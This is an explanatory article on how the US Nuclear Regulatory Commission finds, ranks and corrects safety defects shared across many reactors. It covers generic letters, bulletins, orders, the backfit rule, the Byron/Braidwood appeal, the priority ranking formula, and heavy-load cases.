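# Generic safety issues and generic letters in US nuclear regulation

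## What is a generic safety issue?

A generic safety issue is a weakness common to many nuclear reactors because they share a design, a material, a supplier, a way of operating or a mistake in an analysis. The term comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. In October 1976 the agency's commissioners told their staff to plan how to resolve such issues. In December 1977 Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act, the 1974 law that created the NRC, to require a plan for the most serious ones. The NRC has run a program to resolve generic issues ever since, and its internal directive *Generic Issues Program* (2015) sets out the program's rules. The NRC's catalog of the issues it has handled, *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, has seven groups of entries. Three of the groups are named after the accidents at Three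 Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### How the reactors work

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States uses ordinary water to carry heat away from its core. The core is made of fuel assemblies, which are bundles of thin metal tubes filled with uranium fuel. The tube metal, called cladding, keeps the radioactive products of fission out of the water. The core sits inside a thick steel reactor vessel. The two types of US reactor differ in where the water boils.

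In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR), a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch keeps the water passing through the core liquid. That is more than 60 times the pressure in a car tire, according to an NRC explainer. Pumps circulate this primary water in a closed loop between the reactor vessel and a steam generator, a large heat exchanger full of tubes. The hot primary water runs inside the tubes and boils a separate, secondary supply of water around them. The steam turns a turbine and generator, a condenser turns it back to water, and pumps return the water to the steam generator, as the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* describes. The tube walls keep the two supplies apart, so a leaking tube lets radioactive water into a system that runs outside the reactor building.

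A boiling-water reactor (BWR) sends steam straight from the reactor vessel to the turbine, without a secondary loop or steam generators. Water partly boils as it rises through the core, and equipment above the core removes droplets from the steam. After the steam passes through the turbine, it condenses and the water returns to the vessel. The NRC's *Boiling Water Reactors* describes this sequence.

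In both types, the reactor vessel sits inside a containment, a structure with concrete and steel walls three to five feet thick. In a PWR, the containment is a large building that also encloses the steam generators. A typical BWR has a more compact containment. A drywell surrounds the vessel and connects to a suppression chamber, where a pool of water condenses any steam that escapes.

After the chain reaction stops, the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. According to the NRC's training text *Reactor Concepts Manual*, this decay heat is enough to damage the fuel if nothing removes it. Much of reactor safety is therefore about keeping the core covered with water. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a break or a stuck-open valve drains the reactor system faster than its normal supply can refill it. The worst case in the NRC's glossary entry *Loss of coolant accident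 (LOCA)* is a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

Emergency core cooling systems exist for this event. In a typical PWR, high-pressure pumps handle small breaks, which leave the pressure high. If the pressure falls quickly, compressed nitrogen pushes water from standby tanks into the loop without electricity. Low-pressure pumps then supply large volumes. All these pumps first draw from a storage tank of borated water. The boron absorbs neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction from restarting. When the tank runs dry after a large break, the low-pressure pumps switch to the containment sump, a low point where the spilled water collects, and send that water through a cooler back to the core. Each pumped system has two pumps, either of which is enough alone, and diesel generators supply power if the grid fails.

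If all of this fails, the fuel overheats and the cladding gives way, which is called core damage. Core damage need not harm the public, since the containment may still hold, but most safety analysis is meant to make it rare. Analysts express its likelihood as core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The estimate depends on both a reactor's design and its operation, according to the NRC's *Core damage frequency*. Suppose every reactor in a fleet of 94 has a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year. The fleet would then average one such accident about every 106 years. A defect that doubles the CDF at a single reactor would shorten that interval to about 105 years, while the same defect at all 94 would shorten it to about 53.

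### Who designs, owns and regulates them

The United States had 94 operating commercial reactors at 54 plants in 28 states in March 2026, according to *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry*, a page from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). Their average age was about 44 years. *Operating U.S. commercial power reactors*, from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, lists 63 pressurized water reactors (PWRs) and 31 boiling water reactors (BWRs).

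Four companies designed nearly all US power reactors. General Electric designed the BWRs, and Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox designed the PWRs. The plant lists in the NRC's 2003 training text include 48 Westinghouse units, 14 from Combustion Engineering and 7 from Babcock & Wilcox. Of the Westinghouse units, 29 had the same four-loop layout with 193 fuel assemblies. Several plants on those lists have since closed.

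Power companies own the plants, sometimes jointly. The company that holds the operating license, the licensee, is responsible for safety, and one company may run many reactors. One such company, Constellation, received a federal loan offer to raise the output of eight of its plants (Patel, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan for 1.1 GW of Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC approves reactor designs, issues licenses, writes rules and sends inspectors, but it does not design or operate reactors. In October 2026, for example, it renewed its certification of a newer Westinghouse design (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026).

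Palisades, a PWR in Michigan, shows how different companies can hold these roles over a plant's life. Combustion Engineering designed it, and it began commercial operation in 1971. Entergy closed it in May 2022, and the license then passed to Holtec, which first planned to dismantle the plant and now intends to restart it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that by November 30, 2026, Holtec had loaded the fuel but had not yet started the reactor, so Palisades is not among the 94. A company in Holtec's position inherits any weaknesses in the original design and any promises earlier owners made to fix them.

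### What counts as generic

For the NRC, "generic" means affecting two or more facilities or license holders, but its formal program has further criteria. The issue must be well defined, discrete and technical. The staff must be able to judge its significance without long research, and no other NRC program may already be dealing with it. The NRC's *The Generic Issues Program* (2018) describes the program as being for problems that "do not clearly fit elsewhere". A shared defect that the agency tackles at once by ordering repairs may therefore never become a numbered generic issue. An NRC leaflet includes the question "Is a generic issue the same as a Generic Issue?", and under the directive the answer is no. The capitalized term is a narrow administrative category, while the ordinary phrase covers any safety concern that may affect all plants, several, or a class of them. The ordinary meaning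 is more useful for tracing what happened to real defects, since many of the important ones passed through more than one NRC program.

Two other labels recur in the records. "Generic safety issue" (GSI) is the older name for a generic issue (GI). An "unresolved safety issue" (USI) is the more serious kind that Congress had in mind in 1977. It raises important questions about whether existing safety requirements are adequate and involves conditions "not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants affected". The NRC has not designated a new USI since December 1981 and handles later problems as generic issues.

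### How a defect comes to be shared

The simplest way for plants to share a safety problem is to share a design. The NRC's list of older issues has separate entries for the steam generator tubes of Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants, and others for the Mark I, an early General Electric containment. A problem with a common alloy can affect a wider range of plants. Alloy 600, a nickel-based metal, cracked in PWRs from all three designers. Plants of different designs can also share a supplier, and many used the same company's fire barrier, Thermo-Lag, to protect their electrical cables. Operating chemistry can cause a common problem too. Oxygen dissolved in the water of BWRs helped to crack their stainless steel pipes. Plants can also share a mistaken assumption, such as the early one that debris from a LOCA would block no more than half of a sump's screen.

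These routes overlap. Stress corrosion cracking, which accounts for several of the best-known cases, requires a susceptible metal, tensile stress and a corrosive environment together, so two plants with the same alloy may age differently. Some routes are also easier to trace than others. A designer knows which plants it designed, but records of who bought a particular product may be scattered across the files of dozens of companies. A wrong assumption is even harder to catch, because equipment can match its drawings and pass every inspection while the calculation behind the drawings is wrong.

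Differences in terminology also make it harder to recognize a problem that plants share. Westinghouse calls a certain tank a cold leg accumulator, while Babcock & Wilcox plants call it a core flood tank and Combustion Engineering plants call it a safety injection tank. An engineer at a Westinghouse plant who reads about a problem with core flood tanks has to know that it may also affect the accumulators there.

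### Why sharing matters

If each of 100 plants has a 1% chance of having a defect, those chances can be independent or shared. In the independent case, one plant having the defect doesn't change the chance that another has it. In the shared case, there is a 1% chance that all 100 plants have the defect and a 99% chance that none does.

| | Independent | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of defective plants | 1 | 1 |
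| Chance that no plant is defective | about 37% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one is defective | about 37% | 0 |
| Chance that five or more are defective | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are defective | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The expected number is one in both cases, so averages alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because harm does not simply add up plant by plant. When one plant has to shut for repairs, others can make up the lost power, and specialist crews and spare parts are available. When every plant has the same defect, they all need the same crews and parts at once, and closing them all would remove a source that supplied 17% of US electricity in 2025, according to the EIA. A regulator will then be under strong pressure to let plants run for a while with a known weakness.

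The same arithmetic applies inside a single plant. Suppose each of two backup pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one hidden flaw would disable both, the chance is 1 in 100, because the second pump provides no protection against that flaw.

Sharing also has an advantage, because one discovery can warn everybody. In the independent case, finding the defect at one plant leaves the chance at each of the others at 1%. In the shared case, it raises that chance to 100%, and an inspector who finds one plant sound has cleared the other 99 as well. Real fleets are somewhere in between. If 40 of the 100 plants bought a faulty part, finding it at one of them warns the other 39 but is irrelevant to the remaining 60, so much of the work is identifying which plants bought the part.

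### From report to closure

A generic safety issue goes through seven steps from discovery to closure. The steps often overlap, and the NRC's formal program groups them into three stages, but their order is much the same from case to case.

1. Somebody reports the defect. Most discoveries happen outside the program, and anyone, including a member of the public, may propose an issue. The NRC simplified the procedure in an earlier version of the NRC's *Generic Issues Program*, after a task force on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recommended it.
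2. The NRC and the licensees check which plants have the defect. This can mean searching purchase records, inspecting equipment or redoing calculations.
3. The NRC ranks the problem, chiefly by how much risk it adds. A problem that needs immediate action leaves the generic issues program at this point, or earlier, for the office that can demand it.
4. Licensees may take an interim measure, a temporary step such as extra inspections or a lower operating limit. For issues that stay in the program, the NRC's staff must justify letting plants run without any remedy in the meantime, and must review that justification each time the issue moves forward.
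5. Licensees make the correction. They may replace a part, change a procedure or produce a better analysis, and the NRC may compel them with a rule or an order or prompt them with a letter. The directive's planning figure for this work is up to four years.
6. The NRC verifies the correction, typically by inspection within a further year. The directive allows that this may not apply where the agency has acted through a generic letter, a written request to a class of licensees.
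7. The NRC records closure, its decision that the issue, or one plant's response to it, needs no further action.

The agency's targets are 9 to 18 months to screen a proposal, one to three years to assess it and five to ten years to put the remedy in place, or roughly 7 to 14 years in total.

The NRC considers an accepted generic issue "closed" when it has finished all its own actions, including checks on the licensees' work. It also counts a proposed issue as closed whenever the issue leaves the program, even if the staff rejected it or sent it elsewhere for more study.

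## What can the NRC tell or order every plant to do?

When the NRC learns of a defect that many plants may share, it can issue anything from a notice that needs no answer to a legally binding rule. Its "generic communications" include information notices, regulatory issue summaries, generic letters and bulletins. None of these can require a licensee to change a plant; only an order or a rule can. A formal demand for information requires the licensee to answer questions.

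The table lists the instruments from weakest to strongest. Its first four rows follow the NRC's (2009) directive on its generic communications program. CRGR is the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior NRC managers who check proposals that might impose new requirements on licensed plants.

| Instrument | Purpose | Reply due? | Who reviews it | Public comment first? | Legal force |
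|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Pass on operating experience or research | No | A branch chief | No | None |
| Regulatory issue summary | Explain an NRC position or endorse an industry solution | No | Managers; usually CRGR, informally | Sometimes | None |
| Generic letter | Request information or action on a technical issue | Yes | Office director, CRGR, advisory committee | Yes | Licensee must reply |
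| Bulletin | Request information or short-term action urgently | Yes | The same, but sometimes afterwards | No | Licensee must reply |
| Demand under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Find out whether a license needs changing | Yes, under oath | Executive director or a delegate | Not required | Licensee must reply |
| Order | Change, suspend or revoke a license | Yes | Senior staff or the commissioners | No, but a hearing may follow | Binds the licensees it names |
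| Rule | Set a requirement for a whole class | Only if the rule says so | Commissioners and a White House office | Normally | Binds everyone it covers |

### From notices to rules

In an information notice, the NRC describes a recent event or finding and expects licensees to check whether it applies to them. The notice must not contain a requirement, interpret a regulation or ask for a reply. A regulatory issue summary may go a little further by stating a technical position or inviting licensees to volunteer information. Even so, staff of the Committee to Review Generic Requirements read most drafts for language that "could give the appearance of backfit", meaning a new requirement for an already licensed plant.

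Generic letters and bulletins can both request action, and both require a written response. The main difference is that bulletins are more urgent. The NRC publishes a draft generic letter and gives the public at least 30 days to comment, preferably 60. It issues a bulletin without public comment and can do the internal reviews afterward. NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, a short comparison from about 2002, treats the public comment period as the critical difference. The 2009 directive bars the agency from using a bulletin to request long-term work, and from using either document to require a licensee to promise anything.

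Under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), the NRC can require a licensee to submit written statements, under oath or affirmation, to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The NRC can include this demand in a generic letter or bulletin, or send it alone, as it did after Fukushima. Unless the agency is checking compliance with the plant's existing licensing basis, the NRC's executive director or a delegate must first approve written reasons why the possible safety significance justifies the burden of answering.

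An order changes what a license requires. The NRC must state the violation, hazard or other facts behind it, and the licensee can demand a hearing. If safety requires it, the agency can make the order effective immediately and hold the hearing later. It can send the same order to a class of plants, as it did in 2003 after the corrosion at Davis-Besse and in 2012 after Fukushima. A licensee that disobeys can be fined or lose its license.

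A rule applies to existing and future plants, though a licensee can apply for an exemption. The NRC normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and answers them before the commissioners adopt a final version. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs now reviews NRC rules before both the proposal and the final version, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a policy group.

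### Why a letter can change a plant

A generic letter works largely through the reply, because a company that answers under oath has to examine its plant and put its conclusions on record. If the answer is false or leaves out something important, the company has broken NRC rules even if the plant complies with every requirement. If the examination shows that the plant does not comply, the company must fix it under the existing rule, whatever the letter requested.

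The reply usually contains commitments as well, such as a promise to replace a part by a certain date. A commitment is weaker than a license condition, and the NRC normally treats a broken commitment as a "deviation" rather than a violation. However, the backfit rule lets the agency force a plant to conform to its licensee's written commitments without first showing that the benefits justify the costs. A licensee may also turn a commitment into a license amendment, which is binding.

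The possibility of an order gives licensees another reason to cooperate. A company that offers a remedy keeps some control over the method and timetable, and the NRC avoids having to defend an order at a hearing. The arrangement depends on the NRC checking what licensees tell it. For bulletins and generic letters, the 2009 directive requires staff to consider in advance whether inspectors will need special instructions for these checks. Inspectors have had less time for such work since the NRC approved changes in 2026 that cut safety inspection resources by about 38%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

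### One letter from draft to reply

Generic Letter 2016-01 concerned the pools where plants store used fuel. Many pools have racks with panels of boron-containing material to help prevent a chain reaction. In the letter, the NRC (2016) traced problems with one such material, Boraflex, to the 1980s. It had already sent several information notices and a 1996 generic letter about Boraflex.

Other materials then degraded too. In July 2008, tests at Palisades showed that some Carborundum panels had only about a third of their original boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons. The licensee had not tested the panels routinely, so nobody knew when the loss began or how fast it was. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the licensee calculated in 2010 that its Boraflex would last until 2014. NRC reviewers found the calculation too optimistic, and a new analysis showed that several panels were already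 below the required standard. An acceptable average across a pool does not ensure safety in such cases, because as few as four fuel assemblies may be enough to sustain a chain reaction.

*Issuance of Generic Letter 2016-xx*, a paper from the NRC's executive director to the commissioners, describes how the staff prepared the letter (McCree 2016). The staff published a draft in March 2014 for 45 days of comment, and 11 organizations sent 39 comments. Most objected to the burden, and some asked whether the safety significance justified the time and money. In response, the staff extended the deadline for replies from 90 to 210 days and made clear that they wanted no new analyses or research.

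In September 2014 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, supported the letter but recommended asking less of plants that relied less on the panels. The staff adopted this idea, so a plant that did not rely on panels could reply with a short confirmation, while one that relied on a material with a poor record had to give much more detail. The CRGR asked for minor edits in April 2015, and its chairman concluded that the letter was not a backfit. The White House budget office also had to approve the questions, as it must whenever an agency asks ten or more respondents the same questions.

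The letter went out on April 7, 2016, about 25 months after the draft, and replies were due in early November. The NRC needed more than two and a half years to obtain information that, as McCree noted, licensees should generally have had in their records, but the comments made the request easier to answer and better matched to the risk. McCree also judged that there was no imminent hazard, because the pools had safety margins and the analyses were conservative. If the problem had been urgent, the NRC could have sent a bulletin.

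### The backfit rule

The main limit on the NRC's power to impose new requirements is its own backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a change to a licensed plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one. The definition covers interpretations because a new reading of an old rule can require as much work as a new rule.

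Under the ordinary test, the NRC must show that the change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public or of national security, and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Its analysis must consider the reduction in accident risk, workers' radiation exposure, the cost of installation and lost operating time, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

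Here is a simplified example of the cost test. Suppose a modification costs $3 million and cuts a plant's CDF by 2 in 100,000 per year. Over 20 years it prevents an expected 0.0004 core-damage accidents. If each accident would cost $10 billion, the benefit is $4 million and the modification passes. If the plant has only ten years left to run, the benefit is $2 million and the modification fails. (A real analysis would discount future benefits and estimate the harm in more detail.) If 94 identical plants need the modification, the total costs and benefits are both 94 times as large, so the result is the same and the test gives no extra weight to the defect being shared.

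The NRC does not have to pass this test in two situations:

- **Adequate protection.** If a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC must require it whatever the cost. The same applies when the agency raises the level of protection that it considers adequate. Cost can still influence the choice between methods that would each be sufficient.
- **Compliance.** The NRC can make a plant comply with its license, with existing rules and orders, or with its licensee's written commitments.

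In both cases the agency must document why the exception applies.

The boundary between adequate protection and extra protection comes from two court cases. The NRC adopted the cost test in 1985, when licensees were complaining about the number of new requirements after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the rule because its wording could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The judges held that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow that, but did allow the agency to weigh costs when it required more than adequate protection.

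The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to make the distinction explicit, and the group sued again. It argued, among other things, that the agency had to define "adequate protection". In 1989 the court rejected the challenge and let the NRC decide case by case what protection is adequate. The NRC generally presumes that a plant that meets its regulations is adequately safe. When a plant has a defect that its regulations don't cover, the agency must therefore either decide that its existing requirements are inadequate or show that the correction is worth the money.

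The NRC set up the CRGR in 1981, before this version of the rule, to control the flow of new requirements after Three Mile Island. The CRGR advises the executive director on whether a proposal is a backfit and whether the staff have justified it. It can therefore stop a disguised requirement before licensees see it. Licensees who believe one has got through can appeal.

### The Byron and Braidwood appeal

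The best-known appeal involved Byron and Braidwood, two Illinois plants then owned by Exelon, each with two PWRs. The dispute was about the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that controls the pressure of the primary water. If the emergency cooling pumps start by mistake, they can fill this tank and force water out through safety valves built for steam. If a valve then stuck open, a minor event would become a small LOCA. Exelon assumed in its safety analysis that the valves would close again, and the NRC had accepted this assumption when it approved changes to the plants in 2001 and 2004.

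In October 2015 the NRC's staff concluded that the earlier approvals were wrong and that the plants did not comply with the regulations. The staff invoked the compliance exception, so they did not analyze costs. Exelon appealed and lost at the first level. In September 2016 McCree, the executive director, followed the advice of a special review panel and ruled for Exelon.

When the NRC adopted the 1985 rule, it explained that the compliance exception was for licensees who failed to meet known standards through "omission or mistake of fact". McCree found no such failure at Byron and Braidwood. The staff in 2015 interpreted the standards differently from their predecessors, and a new interpretation has to pass the ordinary test. The ruling did not establish that the valves would work. The staff could still have sought the change by justifying its cost or by showing that adequate protection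 required it.

The decision protects a company that relied on the NRC's written approval, but it also makes a shared defect harder to correct when the defect is a mistaken assumption the NRC accepted. The compliance exception may still apply if the approval rested on false information, but the NRC has to meet a higher standard to reverse a poor judgment by its own engineers who understood the facts. The NRC rewrote its backfit guidance after the case and issued a new directive in 2019.

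### The argument over limits

The industry argues that a company that invests in a plant under one set of requirements needs some assurance that the regulator won't keep changing them for small gains. Modifications can also do harm, since workers receive radiation doses while installing them and added equipment can fail in new ways. Work on minor requirements leaves engineers less time for major ones.

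The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to any use of cost in safety decisions, and the court accepted only part of its argument. A more practical objection is that the test relies on risk estimates that the discovery of a new defect may have just shown to be wrong. If a model omits a failure because nobody had thought of it, its CDF is too low and the calculated benefit of a correction may be too low as well. The backfit rule is also lopsided, because the NRC must justify a substantial increase in safety before it adds a requirement but faces no matching test under the rule for removing one if licensees are free to keep the old arrangement. Plants keep running unchanged while the staff prepare the case for an addition.

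The objections are strongest for poorly understood defects, where a cost-benefit calculation looks more precise than it is. The industry has the better argument for well-understood problems with small consequences, because the owners of 94 reactors can spend a great deal on changes that hardly reduce risk. The adequate-protection exception is supposed to cover the dangerous cases, but it does so only if the NRC is willing to declare that plants which meet all its rules are still not safe enough.

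### How often the NRC uses these tools

The NRC now seldom uses the tools that demand something from the whole fleet. The latest generic letter appears to be Generic Letter 2016-01, although the NRC's *Generic Communications Program* still lists the type as current. The latest bulletin to power reactors appears to be Bulletin 2012-01, about a weakness in electrical supplies found at Byron. The NRC last issued safety orders to large groups of reactors in 2012 and 2013, after Fukushima. Rulemaking is the exception, with 27 rulemakings under way or complete by September 2026 in response to a single executive order.

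Most of the generic communications the agency still sends are information notices and regulatory issue summaries, and it sends fewer notices than it once did. It numbers the notices in sequence each year, and those it cited in the 2016 letter include number 70 of 1993, number 26 of 2009 and number 13 of 2012. The total for all types was already no higher than 60 in any year from 1998 to 2002, judging by the scale of a chart in *Generic Communications Overview* (Gillespie, 2003).

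Part of the decline may be good news, since many of the defects common to an aging fleet are already known. Industry groups also solve some problems themselves, and the NRC can then endorse their solution in a regulatory issue summary. But generic letters are also unattractive to use when they take two years to issue. The counts alone cannot show how much each explanation matters.

### The rules proposed in 2026

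Two proposed rules would change some of these powers. Both carry out Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the NRC in May 2025 to complete sweeping reforms by the end of 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*).

The first proposal, from July, contains 17 measures in 553 pages. The NRC can currently change a certified reactor design if the change would make plants of that design more alike. The proposal would remove "increased standardization" as a reason, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC could still change a design on separate safety grounds. This part of the proposal applies to reactors built from certified designs, such as Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and not to the older plants that make up most of the fleet.

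The September proposal deals with backfits more directly. It aims to update "how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities" (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It would also revise the rules for reporting defects and how applicants for new reactors deal with problems common to operating ones. gHale's list of changes does not give the new backfit test or mention generic letters and bulletins. The proposal's stated emphasis on flexibility and lighter burdens suggests that it would make it harder for the NRC to impose new requirements, but this is an inference.

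Neither rule is final, so the existing backfit rule still applies. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists planned publication dates of February 26, 2027, for the July rule and March 31, 2027, for the September rule. It also lists a separate rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that recommended the graduated replies to the 2016 letter.

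In a letter of September 18, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), some senators questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight. They requested a justification for each requirement that the agency had materially changed or removed, and gave it 15 days to reply.

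## How does the NRC decide which shared problems to fix?

The NRC ranks shared problems so that its staff can work first on those that add the most risk. In 1976, the commissioners asked for a plan covering all generic issues, with a schedule, a priority and a staffing estimate for each task. The 1977 amendment, Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, gave the agency until January 1, 1978, to send Congress its plan for unresolved safety issues and required a progress report every year. The staff met both requirements with one program. The duty to report annually lapsed in 1999, but Section 210 still requires the NRC to keep the program.

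The staff tried four systems for ranking the issues in about two years, according to the NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures*. In 1977 they sorted issues by importance, early in 1978 by type, and later that year by a rough estimate of risk. In early 1979 they tried awarding points for factors such as safety significance and deadline pressure. Then the accident at Three Mile Island raised many new issues, and the staff concluded that the point system was too subjective.

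The replacement method compared the risk a fix would remove with its cost. The staff proposed it in 1981, and the commissioners approved a refined version in December 1983. The results went into NUREG-0933, the catalog *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. (NUREG is the prefix for a series of NRC reports.) A typical entry describes the issue, explains its rank and records how it ended.

### The ranking formula

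About 836 issues went through the program between 1983 and 1999. The program had six steps: identification, ranking, resolution, imposition, implementation and verification. Some issues skipped the ranking. If a problem might need immediate action, the NRC generally used a bulletin or an order, because ranking would have taken too long. Unresolved safety issues skipped it because they already had priority, and issues close to a solution skipped it because they were about to get a full cost-benefit analysis.

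For the rest, analysts had to assume a fix before they could rank the problem. They identified the accidents that the weakness could cause, estimated how much rarer the fix would make them, and priced the fix. Where possible they took accident frequencies from plants' own event reports, and otherwise from earlier risk studies or engineering judgment. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which developed the detailed method for the NRC, allowed two staff-weeks per issue. The analysts then calculated a ratio:

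R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- R is the cost of each unit of public radiation dose avoided, in dollars per person-rem.
- C is the total cost of developing the fix and installing it at every affected plant, in dollars.
- N is the number of affected reactors.
- F is the reduction in accident frequency, in accidents per reactor per year.
- T is the average remaining life of the plants, in years.
- D is the public dose from one accident, in person-rem.

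A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and person-rem measure the total dose to a population. If 1,000 people each receive 1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. N × F × T is the number of accidents the fix should prevent, and multiplying that number by D gives the dose the fix should prevent.

The values of D came from a standard table of doses within 50 miles of an imaginary site. The site had 340 people per square mile and the weather of Moline, Illinois, and nobody evacuated. The costs included the NRC's work and the industry's, plus $300,000 for each day a plant had to stay shut.

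The rank depended on both R and the size of the risk, which the NRC usually measured as the reduction in CDF. A HIGH rank called for the earliest practical solution. The staff planned work on MEDIUM issues over several years, as long as it didn't interfere with the HIGH ones. LOW and DROP both ended work on an issue, though the staff periodically checked whether new information justified reopening the LOW ones. These were the final thresholds:

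| Reduction in CDF, per reactor per year | Rank if R is below $2,000 | Rank if R is above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | LOW | DROP |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | DROP |

Cost could therefore move an issue by only one rank, and for the largest and smallest risks it made no difference.

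The commissioners raised the risk thresholds in July 1993. The NRC's *Priority Ranking Numerical Thresholds Used in Prioritizations Completed Before June 30, 1993* lists the older ones, under which an issue ranked HIGH regardless of cost if it involved more than one large core melt per 100,000 reactor-years. The final threshold was ten times as high. The NRC (1993) explained that the old margin for uncertainty was apparently excessive and that the staff were spending effort on issues that produced no safety improvement. In September 1995, the NRC doubled the $1,000 limit to $2,000.

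### An invented example

Suppose a weakness affects 70 reactors with an average of 25 years left to run. A fix would cut the accident frequency by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and each accident would expose the public to 2.7 million person-rem. (The NRC used that dose for a type of accident in which both core cooling and containment fail.) The fix would prevent 70 × 25 × 0.00001 = 0.0175 accidents, or 47,250 person-rem of exposure. If it costs $50 million for all 70 reactors, R, the cost per person-rem prevented, is about $1,060 and the issue ranks HIGH. At $150 million, R is about $3,170 and the issue ranks MEDIUM.

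Analysts could also subtract the value of the plants that a fix would save, at about $2 billion each, from its cost. In this example the saving is 0.0175 × $2 billion, or $35 million. Subtracting it lowers the two ratios to about $320 and $2,430, which leaves the ranks unchanged. But a fix that cost $120 million would move from MEDIUM to HIGH.

Neither the backfit test nor the ratio gives extra weight to a weakness because many plants share it, but the NRC partly made up for this in the ranking. When more than 30 plants had the weakness, the staff also considered the total risk across all of them and used this total if it gave a higher rank. Under the thresholds before 1993, the invented issue would have ranked HIGH at either price, because its total of 7 core melts per 10,000 years exceeded the fleet-wide threshold of 5.

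### How reliable the rankings were

The NRC described its criteria and estimates as "neither rigorous nor precise". Most of the estimates were very uncertain, and the staff usually lacked the data to calculate how uncertain. They set the risk levels for HIGH and LOW a factor of 100 apart partly because of this uncertainty. When in serious doubt, they generally gave an issue the highest rank that seemed reasonable.

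Issues also overlapped. If a sticking valve and a confusing procedure both contribute to the same accident, correcting either one may prevent it, and analysts who study them separately will count the same benefit twice. Double counting was worst for human error, which plays a part in almost every accident sequence. The NRC thought its estimated benefits from fixing all the human-error issues might add up to twice the total risk from human error.

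The assumed fix could also affect an issue's rank, although the NRC used it only for the calculation and not to decide what it would eventually require. If analysts assumed an expensive fix, R went up and the issue could drop a rank, even though a cheaper fix might exist that nobody had thought of yet. As a partial safeguard, when no fix was evident, the staff could rank the issue on safety alone and then look for an affordable one.

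These weaknesses matter less for ranking than they would for a final decision. The staff only had to sort issues into four broad groups, and analysts who were unsure tended to choose values that overstated the risk. The NRC also warned that the figures were rough comparisons and might not reflect the absolute risk of a particular issue.

### What "resolved" can mean

The NRC called an issue "resolved" when it had established a new requirement or new guidance, or when it had made a documented decision that no change was warranted. Resolution was the third of the program's six steps, so when the NRC required changes, an issue could be "resolved" before any plant had made them.

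Critics say this lets the agency close problems on paper. The handling of heavy loads is a good test of that criticism because the NRC resolved the issue twice. Plants use overhead cranes to lift objects such as the reactor vessel lid and spent fuel casks, which can weigh nearly 100 tons when loaded. A falling cask could crush fuel and release radioactivity, or break through a floor and wreck safety equipment below.

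The NRC designated the problem an unresolved safety issue, A-36, and its catalog lists the issue as resolved in December 1980. That month, the agency sent out *Control of Heavy Loads* (1980), a letter that requested interim measures within 90 days and reports within six and nine months. The issue thus counted as resolved before the first report was due. The first report was to cover basic precautions, such as safe routes for loads, crane inspections and operator training. The second was to cover more expensive protection. A licensee could install devices to keep loads away from fuel, use a crane that could withstand any single failure without dropping its load, or show by analysis that a drop would do tolerable damage.

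In 1985 the NRC decided to require nothing further under the second part. Thompson (1985), in *Completion of Phase II of "Control of Heavy Loads"*, told licensees that the basic precautions had made the risk acceptably small and that a trial review of 20 reactors had found no outstanding safety concern. Thompson, who directed the agency's licensing division, attached a cost-benefit calculation for replacing ordinary cranes in PWRs with ones that could survive a single failure:

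1. Before the precautions, load drops would cause some radioactive release once in 1,000 reactor-years. The better crane would address a quarter of these, or one in 4,000.
2. A quarter of those drops might hit equipment needed for a safe shutdown, and backup systems would fail 1% of the time. That makes one major release in 1.6 million reactor-years.
3. The crane would prevent about 90% of those major releases. With 2.7 million person-rem per accident and 20 years of operation, the benefit is about 30 person-rem per reactor.
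4. The conversion would cost about $30 million per reactor, mostly because of a three-month shutdown. The ratio is therefore about $1 million per person-rem, against a limit of $1,000.

Several of these inputs were little more than guesses, but the margin was so wide that large errors would not have changed the answer. Thompson acknowledged that the frequency of a major release might be 1 in 100,000 or higher at a plant with an unfortunate layout. At 1 in 100,000, the crane would avoid about 540 person-rem at a cost of roughly $56,000 per person-rem.

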